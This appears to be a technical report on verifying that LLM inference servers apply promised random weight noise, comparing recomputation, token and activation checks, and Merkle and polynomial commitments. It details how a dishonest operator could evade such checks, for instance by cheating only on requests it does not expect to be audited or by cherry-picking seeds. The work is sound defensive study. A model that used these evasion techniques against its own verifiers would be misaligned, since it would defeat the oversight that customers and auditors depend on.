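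Replacing a call can be easy in Python, because a running program can swap one function for another in memory without editing or rebuilding the library that contains it. RNGGuard, a tool by Prabhu and colleagues, finds functions that produce random numbers insecurely and uses this feature to replace them with better ones. The operator of a server could use the same feature to turn an honest server into the lazy one, by replacing the function that adds the noise with one that does nothing.

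You and colleagues recommend a quantum hardware random number generator. In their language-model experiment, it reduced successful attacks from 100 in 100 trials to none. In *DiffusionHijack*, it restored the normal variety of pictures, but in that experiment they fed the quantum noise into the model by a route that bypassed the hijacked function. An ordinary, uncompromised generator should have worked just as well by the same route. The experiments show that it helps to get good random numbers past the compromised code, but an outside customer cannot arrange this on a company's server.

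A third paper from the group, *Blind PRNG Hijacking* (You, He and colleagues, 2026), suggests what can happen when some of the altered code stays in place. The attack increased the share of certain chosen words in a language model's output from 22.1% to 61.5%, and switching to the quantum generator reduced it only to 37.0%. The paper attributes the remainder to the words' natural frequency, but it measured that frequency at 22.1%. It also acknowledges that an attacker could still alter the word probabilities after the switch. That may be the better explanation, but the paper includes no experiment to separate the two.

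Customers who add the noise themselves may still not be safe. Dahiya and colleagues point out that a company that receives a customer's noisy picture could clean it with a denoising model and then add different noise. They didn't test this, but if it worked, the customer's own random number generator would make no difference.

### What a server gains by skipping weight noise

A search found no measurements of what a language-model server saves by skipping weight noise, so the argument that operators have a motive to skip it relies mostly on reasoning about how such servers work.

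The largest gain from skipping the perturbation is probably speed. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and servers usually process many requests together using one copy. If every request has its own perturbed weights, 32 simultaneous requests need 32 different versions, or 448 gigabytes if the server stores them all. The server could regenerate the noise instead, but it would have to generate 7 billion Gaussian numbers for every forward pass of every request.

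The closest measurements are of how much better random numbers slow training. RNGGuard's lower-overhead mode increased the time for one pass through the training data from 15 seconds to 22. Prabhu and colleagues also note that Opacus, a library for training with differential privacy, leaves its cryptographic generator off by default because of the overhead. Its developers are open about this, but it shows that people do give up good randomness for speed.

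A server that skips the noise can also reuse work. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to the model, and the server can save the intermediate results for that text. Those results depend on the weights, so fresh noise makes them wrong for the next request, and an honest server has to recompute them.

Another motive for leaving out the noise is better answers, and studies of other kinds of noise provide some evidence for it. Dahiya and colleagues note that classifiers become less accurate as randomised smoothing adds more noise to their inputs, and the embedding noise that Hase and colleagues tested made ordinary answers somewhat worse. If weight noise has the same effect, a company could advertise the protection but leave out the noise to avoid the loss in quality. The temptation would be greatest when the noise is meant to provide differential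 privacy, since customers would see the better answers but not the lost privacy.

A company might also want to keep a particular behaviour, such as a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding noise to a classifier's input can disable a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Whether adding noise to the weights would do the same is unproven, but the possibility would give a company that wanted to protect a backdoor a reason not to add it.

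More simply, the server can try several noise vectors and keep the one that gives the answer its operator wants. Suppose two tokens are so close that honestly generated noise would put each of them first half the time. A server that tries five independent noise vectors has a 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%, chance of finding one that favours the operator's preferred token. It can still send the correct seed and a valid VRF proof with the answer. Yuan and colleagues expect a cloud provider accused of tampering with dropout to reply that "it's all about probability", and this server's operator could say the same, since honestly generated noise would have produced that token half the time.

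## Checking the logits by recomputation

Anyone with the base weights can do a logit check by adding the noise for a particular request to those weights, running the request again, and comparing the logits with the server's. Because the customer can calculate what the noise should have produced, a cheating operator can't blame a mismatch on chance.

### Replaying a request

The verifier, who may be the customer or someone the customer trusts, needs the base weights W, the prompt, the seed y and the random numbers that the server used to choose tokens. The check has four steps:

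1. Verify the VRF proof and confirm that W matches the server's commitment.
2. Expand y into noise and form W' = W + s·G(y).
3. Run W' over the prompt followed by the server's answer, which gives the logits at every position in the answer.
4. Compare these with the server's logits. If the server returned only text, choose each token again with the same random numbers and compare the tokens.

In step 3 the verifier computes, for each token, what W' would have produced after the same preceding text, so one mismatch doesn't affect the comparison of later tokens. The verifier can also process the whole answer in parallel, while the server had to generate it one token at a time. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) put the typical speed-up at three to ten times in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. Per-request noise reduces that speed-up because the verifier has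 to generate a noise value for every weight on each request.

Many customers never see logits. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. Only 164 returned log probabilities, and those covered just the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Log probabilities are nearly as useful as logits, because the difference between two tokens' log probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

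In the two-weight example, the verifier computes a logit of 1.54 and the lazy server, which ran plain W, reports 1.50. If honest reruns typically differ by 0.001, the gap of 0.04 is 40 times the numerical noise, and the verifier can catch the server from a single token. If honest reruns differ by 0.1, the gap is smaller than the noise, and the verifier needs many tokens to detect it.

The verifier must also round the way the server does. Servers commonly use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits. A server that stores 1.03 and −0.52 in bfloat16 rounds them to 1.03125 and −0.51953125 and gets a logit of about 1.543. A server that stores W and the noise separately, and adds their contributions at the end, gets about 1.540. The logits differ by 0.003 even though both servers are honest. Rounding can also erase small noise. For example, adding 0.003 to a weight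 of 1.00 leaves it at 1.00, because the next bfloat16 number is about 1.0078. The published specification must therefore define how the server forms W' and in what precision.

### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the order of the operations affects the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds away each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A forward pass contains billions of additions, and different chips and software libraries do them in different orders.

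The order can change even on one machine. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* observes that commercial models give varying answers even when they always pick the most likely token. The developer Simon Willison quotes the post's conclusion that the main cause is the changing load on the server. A common explanation is instead that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums, so a customer's logits depend slightly on how many other people are using the service.

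A tiny rounding difference early in an answer may change which of two nearly tied tokens is selected, which can then change the rest of the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports significant differences in responses after changes to the batch size, the number of chips or the chip version, especially in models that reason at length before answering. In one experiment by Thinking Machines, a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs with greedy selection.

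Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities using four models and batches of 2 to 16 prompts. The probabilities varied most between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less near 0 or 1. This is partly because a small change d in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)·d, which is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. The effect of weight noise shrinks by the same factor, so a verifier who compares probabilities shouldn't use one fixed tolerance for all of them.

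Some newer software eliminates the variation on a given type of chip. *CoRun* (2026) tested 32 prompts on each of three models, first alone and then in a batch of 32, and got identical tokens and log probabilities every time, for answers of up to eight tokens. *EigenAI* (2026) reports bit-identical results across 10,000 runs on two separate machines with Nvidia H100 chips. Logits from an older chip, the A100, differed from the H100's by about 10⁻⁷, so the system assigns verifiers with the same type of chip as the server. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens at normal speed, replays them in a fixed order of arithmetic, and rolls back any that disagree.

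With software like this, the verifier can require an exact match, and a server that leaves out even very weak noise will usually fail on the first logit. But the *CoRun* and *EigenAI* tests kept the weights fixed. A server that uses fresh weights for each request can't put several requests through one shared matrix multiplication, which may make its results more consistent. If it computes W's contribution for the whole batch and adds each request's noise separately, the batch size affects the results again.

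### How many tokens the check needs

When an exact match is out of reach, the verifier can average over many tokens. Let sd be the standard deviation of the numerical noise on one logit, and gap the difference between the logit that W' should give and the one the cheating server reports. The average error over n tokens has standard deviation sd/√n. The verifier picks a threshold that an honest server rarely exceeds and a cheating one rarely falls below. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal quantiles for the two error rates, the threshold must be at least z₁·sd/√n and at most gap − z₂·sd/√n. Setting these equal gives

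n = ((z₁ + z₂) · sd / gap)².

Suppose the verifier accepts false alarms in 0.1% of checks and misses in 1%. Then z₁ = 3.09 and z₂ = 2.33.

| sd / gap | Example | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | Gap 0.04, numerical noise 0.001 | 1 |
| 2 | Gap 0.04, numerical noise 0.08 | 118 |
| 2.5 | Gap 0.04, numerical noise 0.1 | 184 |
| 10 | Gap 0.04, numerical noise 0.4 | About 2,930 |

Noise too weak to change the answers much is also hard to detect. Making the server's noise scale s five times larger makes the gap about five times larger, which moves the verifier from the bottom row of the table to the row that needs 118 tokens.

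Weight noise raises some logits and lowers others, so the average difference would tend towards zero for both honest and cheating servers. To avoid this problem, the verifier can also run plain W, which gives the exact shift the noise should have caused at each token. The slope of the observed shifts plotted against the predicted ones should be close to 1 for an honest server and close to 0 for one that ran plain W or drew unrelated noise. A server that secretly halved s would give a slope of about 0.5. The formula still holds if gap means the root-mean-square shift.

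Without the seed, a verifier could only test whether the server's logits scatter around those of plain W a little more than numerical noise would explain. When sd/gap is 10, this test needs nearly 590,000 tokens, about 200 times as many as the test that uses the seed.

The formula relies on two assumptions that may not hold: that numerical errors on different tokens are independent, and that honest and cheating servers have errors of the same size. Each token's logits depend on saved results from earlier tokens, so errors carry over. If the errors on any two tokens in an answer had a correlation of just 0.01, then 2,930 tokens from that answer would give only as much evidence as about 97 independent ones, and an answer of any length would give no more evidence than 100 independent tokens. Taking a few tokens from each of many requests is therefore better. The error rates also apply to each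 check, so a company that ran a million checks a day on honest servers would get about a thousand false alarms.

If the server returns only text, the verifier has less evidence. In the example, the honest and lazy servers choose the same token under greedy selection, so the verifier can't tell them apart. With random sampling and shared random numbers, they choose different tokens about 0.6% of the time, or once in 170 tokens. Without numerical noise, one such difference would expose the lazy server, and the chance of seeing at least one would reach 99% after about 780 tokens like the one in the example. With access to the logit, the verifier would need only one token.

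### Token-DiFR

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a practical check that uses only the returned tokens. It takes advantage of a common way to sample, the Gumbel-max trick. The server draws a random number gᵢ from a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, for each token i in the vocabulary. It then picks the token with the largest value of

zᵢ + T·gᵢ,

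where zᵢ is the logit and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness the server allows. This gives the same probabilities as drawing directly from the model's distribution. Since the server expands all the gᵢ from a sampling seed, anyone with that seed can repeat the draw.

The verifier recomputes the logits, adds the same random numbers and picks the token with the highest total. The score for the server's token is that highest total minus the total for the server's token. It is zero if the server returned the same token, small if the two totals are close and large if the server's token is far below the highest. Karvonen and colleagues cap very large scores and then average over a batch of tokens.

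They tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and collected roughly a million tokens for each configuration. The honest configurations used different chips and different ways of dividing the work between them. The dishonest ones included 4-bit quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of 16 levels to save memory, and storing results from earlier tokens in 8 bits. Over 98% of tokens matched between honest servers and the verifier.

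The headline result is that Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the probability that a random dishonest batch looks more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A stricter version counts only thresholds that give less than 1% false alarms, and by this measure the same result was 0.977. These are the strict scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models:

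| Tokens in the batch | 4-bit weights | 8-bit saved results | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The temperature change went undetected because the verifier had to tolerate several kinds of hardware that an honest server might use. When the server and verifier used the same chips and software, Token-DiFR detected the change within a few thousand tokens.

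Software can affect the scores more than hardware does. Karvonen and colleagues also ran the unmodified Qwen3-30B-A3B with a different library, Hugging Face's. The worst 1% of its tokens scored at least 2.26, compared with 1.35 for the 4-bit model. An honest server thus looked worse than a dishonest one, and the researchers excluded these runs from their main honest group. A company that randomises its weights should therefore specify which software its verifiers should use.

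The researchers also audited five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, using greedy selection and about half a million tokens from each. Groq scored close to the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow scored close to the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template for wrapping the customer's prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A logit check tests the whole procedure at once, so a high score doesn't show which part went wrong.

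Checking each token against the sampling seed also makes the test harder to cheat. A simpler check measures only whether the answer is about as probable as it should be under the model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that check by adjusting the temperature of a quantised model until the average probability looked right. The same adjustment did not defeat Token-DiFR, which uses the seed.

### Checks on activations

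Tokens carry little information, since a slightly wrong model usually picks the same token as the correct model. Activation-DiFR, from the same researchers, compares the model's internal activations instead. At each chosen token, the server multiplies a vector of several thousand activations by a random matrix that it shares with the verifier. This compresses the vector to a few numbers, which the server sends with the answer. The verifier does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the two results.

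Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation of Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and with a strict score of 1.000 from four. But in small batches, an otherwise honest server that used the wrong sampling seed got an ordinary AUC of about 0.85, although the seed doesn't affect the forward pass over a given text. Its strict score was close to 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues saw a similar effect with another measure, and attributed it to hardware differences that the classifier had learned to recognise. A verifier with a lenient threshold may therefore be detecting a difference in hardware.

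*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records only the largest activations. Rounding affects small values most, because they often result from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, while large values tend to change little when the order of arithmetic changes. Every 32 tokens, the server takes the 128 largest activations in the last layer and encodes their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial. Each record takes up 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed to store all the activations.

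In TOPLOC, the verifier recomputes the activations and compares them with the originals. It compares their floating-point exponents, which give each number's approximate size, and their mantissas, which give its digits. For bfloat16, the check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas of the remaining values differ by more than 10 steps on average or 8 at the median. Across different chips and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Swapping one model for another produced at least 125, and adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67. TOPLOC classified every run correctly in these tests.

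Those changes were large, and the tolerances allow small ones. Between 1 and 2, bfloat16 numbers are 1/128 apart, so 1.50 and 1.54 differ by five steps. If every recorded activation were off by five steps, the mantissa differences would stay within both limits. Eight steps is 3% to 6% of a value, depending on where it falls between two powers of two. A server that skipped adding weak noise to the weights could stay within that margin. Ong and colleagues say that slight updates to a model's weights are significantly harder to detect than a change of model.

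Activation checks also can't show that the model chose the text, only that the text is consistent with a forward pass, as Rinberg and colleagues point out. A server could write the answer with plain W, run W' once over the finished text, and send the activations from that run. It would then need only one fast parallel pass with the perturbed weights, instead of using them to generate every token. Replaying the token choices with the sampling seed closes this gap. The server could still use plain W for a first draft, but it would have to correct every token that W' would have chosen differently, so the customer would get the answer that W' would have given.

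### Whether the tests cover random weight noise

Karvonen and colleagues list no configuration for DiFR that adds random noise to the weights, and Ong and colleagues' experiments with TOPLOC don't add any either. A search found no experiment in which a verifier who knew the seed had to tell a perturbed model from its base.

Chauvin and colleagues ran the closest published test. They made 58 altered versions of each of five models by fine-tuning, deleting weights, or adding independent Gaussian noise to every parameter, with a standard deviation between 2⁻¹⁵ (about 0.00003) and 1. Their method sends a model the letter "x" ten times, averages the log probabilities of the first token of the reply, and compares the averages with those of the original model. Its AUC over all the alterations was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a method based on multiple-choice questions and 0.670 for one based on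 longer answers. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

That is encouraging, but the task was different. Each altered model kept the same noise, so all ten queries measured the same change. A randomising server draws new noise for each request, and averaging ten of its replies would mostly average the noise away, so the verifier has to replay each request with that request's seed. The weakest noise in the test may also have been weaker than its stated size, because Chauvin and colleagues applied their changes in bfloat16. For weights of around 0.02, rounding would cancel noise of 2⁻¹⁵ more than 95% of the time.

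Quantisation is another rough guide, because rounding errors resemble random noise. If the 16 levels of 4-bit quantisation are evenly spaced across three standard deviations of the weights on either side of zero, the typical rounding error is about 11% of the weights' standard deviation. Weight noise of that size should be about as easy to detect as 4-bit quantisation, which Token-DiFR detected within a few hundred tokens. Practical quantisation schemes space their levels more efficiently, so the comparable noise is probably smaller. There is no good evidence on whether noise at 1% of the weights' standard deviation would be detectable.

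### Reference logits computed in advance

Replaying a request takes enough hardware to run the model, which most customers don't have. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran et al., 2026) avoids this requirement by having a trusted party compute some reference logits once for everyone to use.

The customer hides three extra tokens, called sentinels, at random places in an encrypted prompt. The sentinels and the real prompt do not affect each other. The server computes the logits for every position without being able to tell which are sentinels, and the customer compares the sentinels' logits with the stored values.

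Pal and colleagues added up the absolute differences over all the logits at the three positions. Honest reruns differed by at most 10.9, while a single step of fine-tuning produced a difference of at least 471, so they suggest a threshold of 15 to 20. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the smallest fine-tuning difference is roughly 0.001 per logit. Honest reruns of Llama differed by about 0.00001 per logit, so a gap of 0.04 would be easy to detect under similar conditions.

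When a server is supposed to randomise its weights, though, the method passes a lazy server that runs the base weights W and fails an honest one that runs the randomised weights W', because the stored logits come from W. Nobody can prepare reference logits for W' in advance, because nobody should know the seed that early. Someone could compute the sentinels' logits under W' after the request, but they would need the weights and hardware that the method was meant to make unnecessary.

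A second protocol in the same paper comes closer to detecting whether noise was applied, although the customer supplies the noise. The customer picks one of 100 noise patterns and mixes it into the prompt's embeddings before encrypting them. A small trained predictor then identifies the pattern from the model's final activations. Its accuracy was about 99%, with no loss in the model's performance. A server that skips part of the prompt has at best a 1 in 100 chance of matching the pattern there. But the protocol requires a correct prediction at every token, and if errors at different tokens were independent, an honest server would fail on 63% of 100-token prompts. Detecting noise in the weights this way would require training a predictor to recognise billions of values from their effect on the output, or at least to recognise which of a small set of seeds produced them.

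### When to disclose the seed

The verifier needs y to rebuild W', but a client who knew y before choosing a prompt could also rebuild W' and tailor an attack to it. The server should therefore keep y secret until it has received the prompt. Sending y with the answer is safe if the server uses it only once, because old seeds don't help a client predict new ones.

Each y should be used only once, but a client who retries a failed request with the same nonce and request id gets the same y. If the client already knows y, it could retry with a different prompt and attack known weights. Including a hash of the prompt in the VRF input prevents this, because a new prompt then gets a new y. The same problem arises if a server keeps one set of perturbed weights for a whole conversation so that it can reuse saved results. In that case, the server shouldn't reveal y until the conversation ends, and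 the client would have to wait until then to check it.

A server that adds noise for differential privacy can never disclose the seed, so its customers can't check the logits by ordinary recomputation.

### Changes to the weights that don't reach the logits

Different weights can compute exactly the same function. The attention layers of a language model, which work out how strongly each token should draw on the others, contain two matrices called the query and key projections, W_Q and W_K. In a simple attention layer, the scores depend on these matrices only through the product W_Qᵀ·W_K. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, describe a defence that takes any invertible matrix O and replaces the two projections with

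W_Q' = (O⁻¹)ᵀ·W_Q and W_K' = O·W_K.

The product is then W_Qᵀ·O⁻¹·O·W_K = W_Qᵀ·W_K, as before. If the weights were single numbers, a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 would give the same product, 6, as weights of 1 and 6.

Repeatedly changing the weights is meant to stop a thief who steals them in pieces from fitting the pieces together, although Brown and colleagues found that an attacker can largely undo the changes. If a company promised this kind of randomisation and seeded O with a VRF, a logit check couldn't show whether the server had applied O. In exact arithmetic, the logits would be identical for every prompt either way. At most, the rounding would differ.

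The limitation is milder for Gaussian weight noise. The noise almost always changes the function the model computes, so skipping it changes some logits. But a passing check shows only that the server's weights behave like W' on the prompts it answered. The weights might be a rotated copy of W', or they might differ from W' only in parts of the model that those prompts barely use. This is a problem for a customer who was relying on the noise to protect the stored weights, but not for one who cares only about the answers.

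### Access to the weights and servers that expect a check

All these replays require the base weights. Karvonen and colleagues say their methods let customers check open-weight models and let companies check their own servers, but don't let outsiders check a closed model. A company could give its weights to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, but customers would then have to trust the auditor. Cryptographic proofs can remove the need to hand over the weights, but they require much more computation.

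A company may also run its server properly only for requests that it thinks are checks. Greedy requests are easy to check because the verifier needs no sampling seed, and *DiFR* can check them without the company's cooperation. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that a company could run the proper model for greedy requests and a cheaper one for everything else. A randomising server could likewise add its noise only to greedy requests. Chauvin and colleagues' one-letter prompt is even easier to recognise, and a company could store the right reply to it or refuse to answer. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models for requests made through OpenRouter, which blocked one-token checks by that route.

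The best remedy is to choose which requests to check after the server has answered them, so that it cannot predict which ones will be checked. A verifier can replay old requests if someone has kept the prompts, seeds and answers. It can pick a small random share of ordinary traffic, as *IMMACULATE* (2026) does to limit the overhead of cryptographic proofs. The customer should keep the records, with the server's signature on each answer. If the server keeps them, it can wait to see which requests the verifier picks, rerun those with the noise switched on, and submit the new answers as the originals.

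## Committed weights and activations checked at random places

A customer who lacks the hardware to rerun a model can still check small pieces of the computation. The server commits to its weights and to the intermediate numbers it computed, the customer picks a few places at random, and the server reveals what it committed to there. The customer reads only a tiny share of the data, so the check takes little work but can miss errors.

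### Merkle trees and random challenges

The usual way to commit to a long list of numbers is a Merkle tree. The server hashes each number, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats until a single hash remains, the root. For four numbers with hashes h₁ to h₄, it computes

h₁₂ = Hash(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = Hash(h₃, h₄), root = Hash(h₁₂, h₃₄).

To open the third number, the server sends it along with h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier recomputes h₃, h₃₄ and the root, and compares this root with the one it already has. To substitute a different number without being detected, the server would need two inputs with the same hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find those for a good hash function. The root is 32 bytes however long the list is. For 7 billion weights the tree has 33 levels, so an opening contains 33 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

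An opening also reveals the hash of a neighbouring number, here h₄. A 16-bit weight has only 65,536 possible values, so the verifier could hash them all and find the one that matches. A server that wants to keep its weights private should therefore hash each weight together with a separate random value.

The server must commit before it knows which places the verifier will pick. Some protocols save a round of messages by computing the places from a hash of the commitment, but then a cheating server can keep changing its fabricated numbers until the hash selects places that miss them. Lim and Yong (2026) measured this attack on GPT-2 in *Seal, Then Sample*, and each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. In the running example, the VRF output y can't be used to pick the places either, because the server knows y before it commits. The client has to send a second random value after it receives the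 commitment.

### Testing the perturbed weights

Suppose the server has committed to W in advance, and for each request it also commits to the perturbed weights W'. The verifier picks a position i, the server opens W_i and W'_i, and the verifier checks that

W'_i = W_i + s·G(y)_i,

rounded as the server's specification prescribes. In the two-weight example, an honest server opens the first position as 1.00 and 1.03, which matches the noise of 0.03. A server that left the weight at 1.00 fails. The verifier needs y for this, and an expansion G that can produce the noise at one position without producing all the rest. Hashing the seed together with the position would do.

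If a fraction p of the weights is wrong, k random openings all miss the wrong ones with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. If 10% of the weights were left unperturbed, 44 openings would all miss them with probability 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%.

| Share of weights left unperturbed | Openings needed for 99% detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |

These numbers don't depend on the model's size. Opening 44 positions in both trees takes about 93 kilobytes for 7 billion weights. But a server could perturb everything except one small, influential layer, so the verifier should draw some positions from every layer.

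A server can pass this test by building W' only to show the verifier and then running plain W. Committing to a new W' for every request also takes a lot of computation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that hashing the roughly 96-gigabyte training state of an 8-billion-weight model took about 15 seconds on a computer with an Apple M3 chip. At that rate, hashing the 14 gigabytes of a 7-billion-weight model would take about two seconds, and a tree with a separate leaf for every weight would take much longer.

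### Testing the forward pass

To show that it ran W', the server also has to commit to the trace, the record of activations from the forward pass. In a simple layer, each activation is

a_j = φ(Σᵢ w'ᵢⱼ·aᵢ),

where the aᵢ are activations from the layer before, the w'ᵢⱼ are perturbed weights and φ is a fixed function. The verifier picks an activation, and the server opens it along with its inputs and the base weights that connect them. The verifier adds the noise to those weights and recomputes the activation. In the example, with inputs 2 and 1, the result should be 1.54. If the lazy server committed to 1.50, the test fails. Because the verifier forms the perturbed weights itself, the server no longer needs to commit to W' at all.

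Rounding is less of a problem here than when the verifier reruns the whole model, because each test starts from the server's own committed inputs, so errors don't build up from layer to layer. If the noise is independent of the weights and 1% of their typical size, it changes a weighted sum by about 1% of the sum's typical size, while storing the result in bfloat16 changes it by at most 0.4%. So a few activations might be enough to catch a server that ran W without the noise and committed to the real trace. This is a rough estimate, and no published experiment has tested it.

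Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) built a protocol around tests like this in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. They first tried picking single activations at random, but found that two models often differ noticeably only in the later layers, so many of the tests passed despite the difference. Now the client's random challenge selects a path from one output back to the input, with one activation in each earlier layer, and the client recomputes every activation along it.

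In the main experiment, the server was supposed to run the chat version of Llama-2-7B but ran the base version. The two versions' weights differ by about 5% on average. Along random paths, their activations differed by an average of 0.013 in the first block of layers and 0.267 in the last. Another experiment compared two small image classifiers, one trained on dogs and cats and the other on dogs and squirrels. Over 176,100 paths on pictures of dogs, the smallest average difference was 0.070.

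The protocol took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the trace of Llama-2-7B, and the client's checks took 12.4 milliseconds. On the same computer, zkLLM, which proves the entire inference cryptographically, took 388 seconds to produce its proof. Anchuri and colleagues' proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes against zkLLM's 183 kilobytes, because it contains the actual activations and weights. About half of it is weights, so a few thousand proofs could reveal much of a 7-billion-weight model. Anchuri and colleagues suggest wrapping the path in a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the path is correct without revealing its numbers.

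Anchuri and colleagues' formal guarantee probably doesn't cover weight noise. It applies to a server that runs a different model, commits to that model's real trace, and gets outputs that differ from the correct ones by more than a set amount. Weight noise is usually meant to leave the outputs nearly unchanged. Noise at 1% of the weights' size is also only a fifth as large as the difference between the two Llama models. They leave for future work the question of how well an attacker could hide in the rounding errors of low-precision models.

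A server could also forge the trace. Several methods of forgery were tested, including an optimiser that searched for activations leading to the desired output. Its smallest average error in about 3.5 million path evaluations was 0.373, so the forgeries were far from passing the check. But a better attacker would falsify a single activation and compute everything after it correctly. One random path then finds the false activation with probability at most 1/N, where N is the number of activations in the widest layer.

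With N = 4,096, the width of Llama-2-7B's main layers, the client would need about 18,900 paths to catch this attacker with 99% probability. At 3.4 megabytes each, the proofs would total 64 gigabytes, more than four times the size of the model. The attacker still has to run W' almost everywhere, so this kind of cheating doesn't save any work, but it would suit a company that wanted a particular answer.

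### Checking whole layers

Verifiers are more likely to catch a single false number if they check larger pieces. For example, a verifier can check a matrix product Y = W'·X with Freivalds' check, which picks a random row of numbers r and compares r·Y with (r·W')·X. In exact arithmetic, one wrong entry in Y almost always makes the two differ. Lim and Yong use this method only as a separate diagnostic. If the verifier keeps r secret, it can compute r·W once and reuse it. If the weights get fresh noise on every request, the verifier also needs r·G(y), so it has to generate all the noise for that layer each time.

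Lim and Yong's main protocol divides the forward pass into chunks. The server commits to the activations at every boundary between chunks and proves cryptographically that it computed the selected chunks correctly. These always include the two chunks that contain the prompt and the answer, and the rest are selected at random. Llama-2-70B's forward pass has 163 chunks, and in the one run they report, the server proved those two plus three random ones. Producing the proof took 21 minutes, and verifying it took 46 seconds.

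If M chunks are open to random selection, b of them are false and the verifier samples s, the chance of missing every false one is

C(M − b, s) / C(M, s),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With M = 161, b = 1 and s = 3, the verifier picks the false chunk with probability 3/161, or about 1.9%. A server that made the same false claim on every request would face a 95% chance of detection only after 160 audits. But a server that left out the weight noise everywhere would falsify nearly every chunk, and almost any sample would expose it.

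Fresh noise would also make the protocol slower. Lim and Yong commit to the model's weights once and reuse that commitment for every request. They also prove twelve requests together in about a sixth of the time twelve separate proofs would take, because most of the work involves the weights. Requests with different perturbed weights couldn't share that work.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomials in place of most of the hashing. It reports that committing and proving took 98.6 milliseconds after a ten-second inference with the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an overhead of 0.97%. The client's checks took 12 milliseconds and needed no graphics processor. Across several attacks, the method detected 96.0%, compared with 82.6% for Ong and colleagues' TOPLOC. One of the attacks added noise to the weights, whereas in the running example the honest server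 runs the noisy weights and the cheat runs the plain ones.

These commitments are also additive, which suits weight noise. Anyone can combine a commitment to W with a commitment to the scaled noise to get the commitment to W'. A verifier could then test every weight at once instead of 44 of them, provided the server uses exact integer arithmetic. Someone still has to compute the commitment to billions of noise values, but this requires only the seed, not the model. Baser and colleagues list checks of this kind among the uses of their commitments, though not for weight noise.

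Their verifier doesn't check every layer. If it selects a layer with probability p, and then tests k random entries in it of which a fraction ρ are wrong, it catches the server with probability at least

p·(1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ).

With ρ = 10% and k = 44, the bracketed term is 99%. If the verifier selects that layer a quarter of the time, the overall probability is just under 25%, and testing more entries would barely raise it.

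Baser and colleagues prefer to check layers where tampering is likely to change the output. An attacker who knew which layers the verifier always checked could avoid detection every time by tampering with others, although only 4.0% of such attacks changed the output. When the verifier chose layers at random, 19.8% of attacks escaped detection, and 10.6% of all attacks both escaped detection and changed the output. If the company promised noise in every layer, the customer should prefer random checks, because missing noise breaks the promise even if the output stays the same.

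The method also can't detect errors smaller than its rounding tolerance, which could be a problem if the noise is weak. It needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret numbers and must then destroy them, because anyone who kept them could open a commitment to false values.

In LambdaClass' *CommitLLM*, which is still under development, the server sends a short receipt with each answer and opens the trace only if the client asks. The client checks the trace on an ordinary processor against the committed weights, settings and rule for choosing tokens. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, which developed the protocol with LambdaClass, reports that recording the trace adds 12% to 14% to the server's work. A routine check of Llama 70B takes 1.3 milliseconds per token. The published tests cover three open-weight models with fixed 8-bit weights. To cover weight noise,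 the committed settings would also have to include the noise scale, the expansion and the VRF public key.

### Two meanings of "uses a VRF"

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses a VRF, but not to randomise the model. It describes a network in which independent owners of graphics processors run parts of a language model for strangers. For each request, a scheduler assigns one worker to each part of the model and selects several verifiers. The verifiers rerun the computation in one parallel pass and compare their activations with the workers'.

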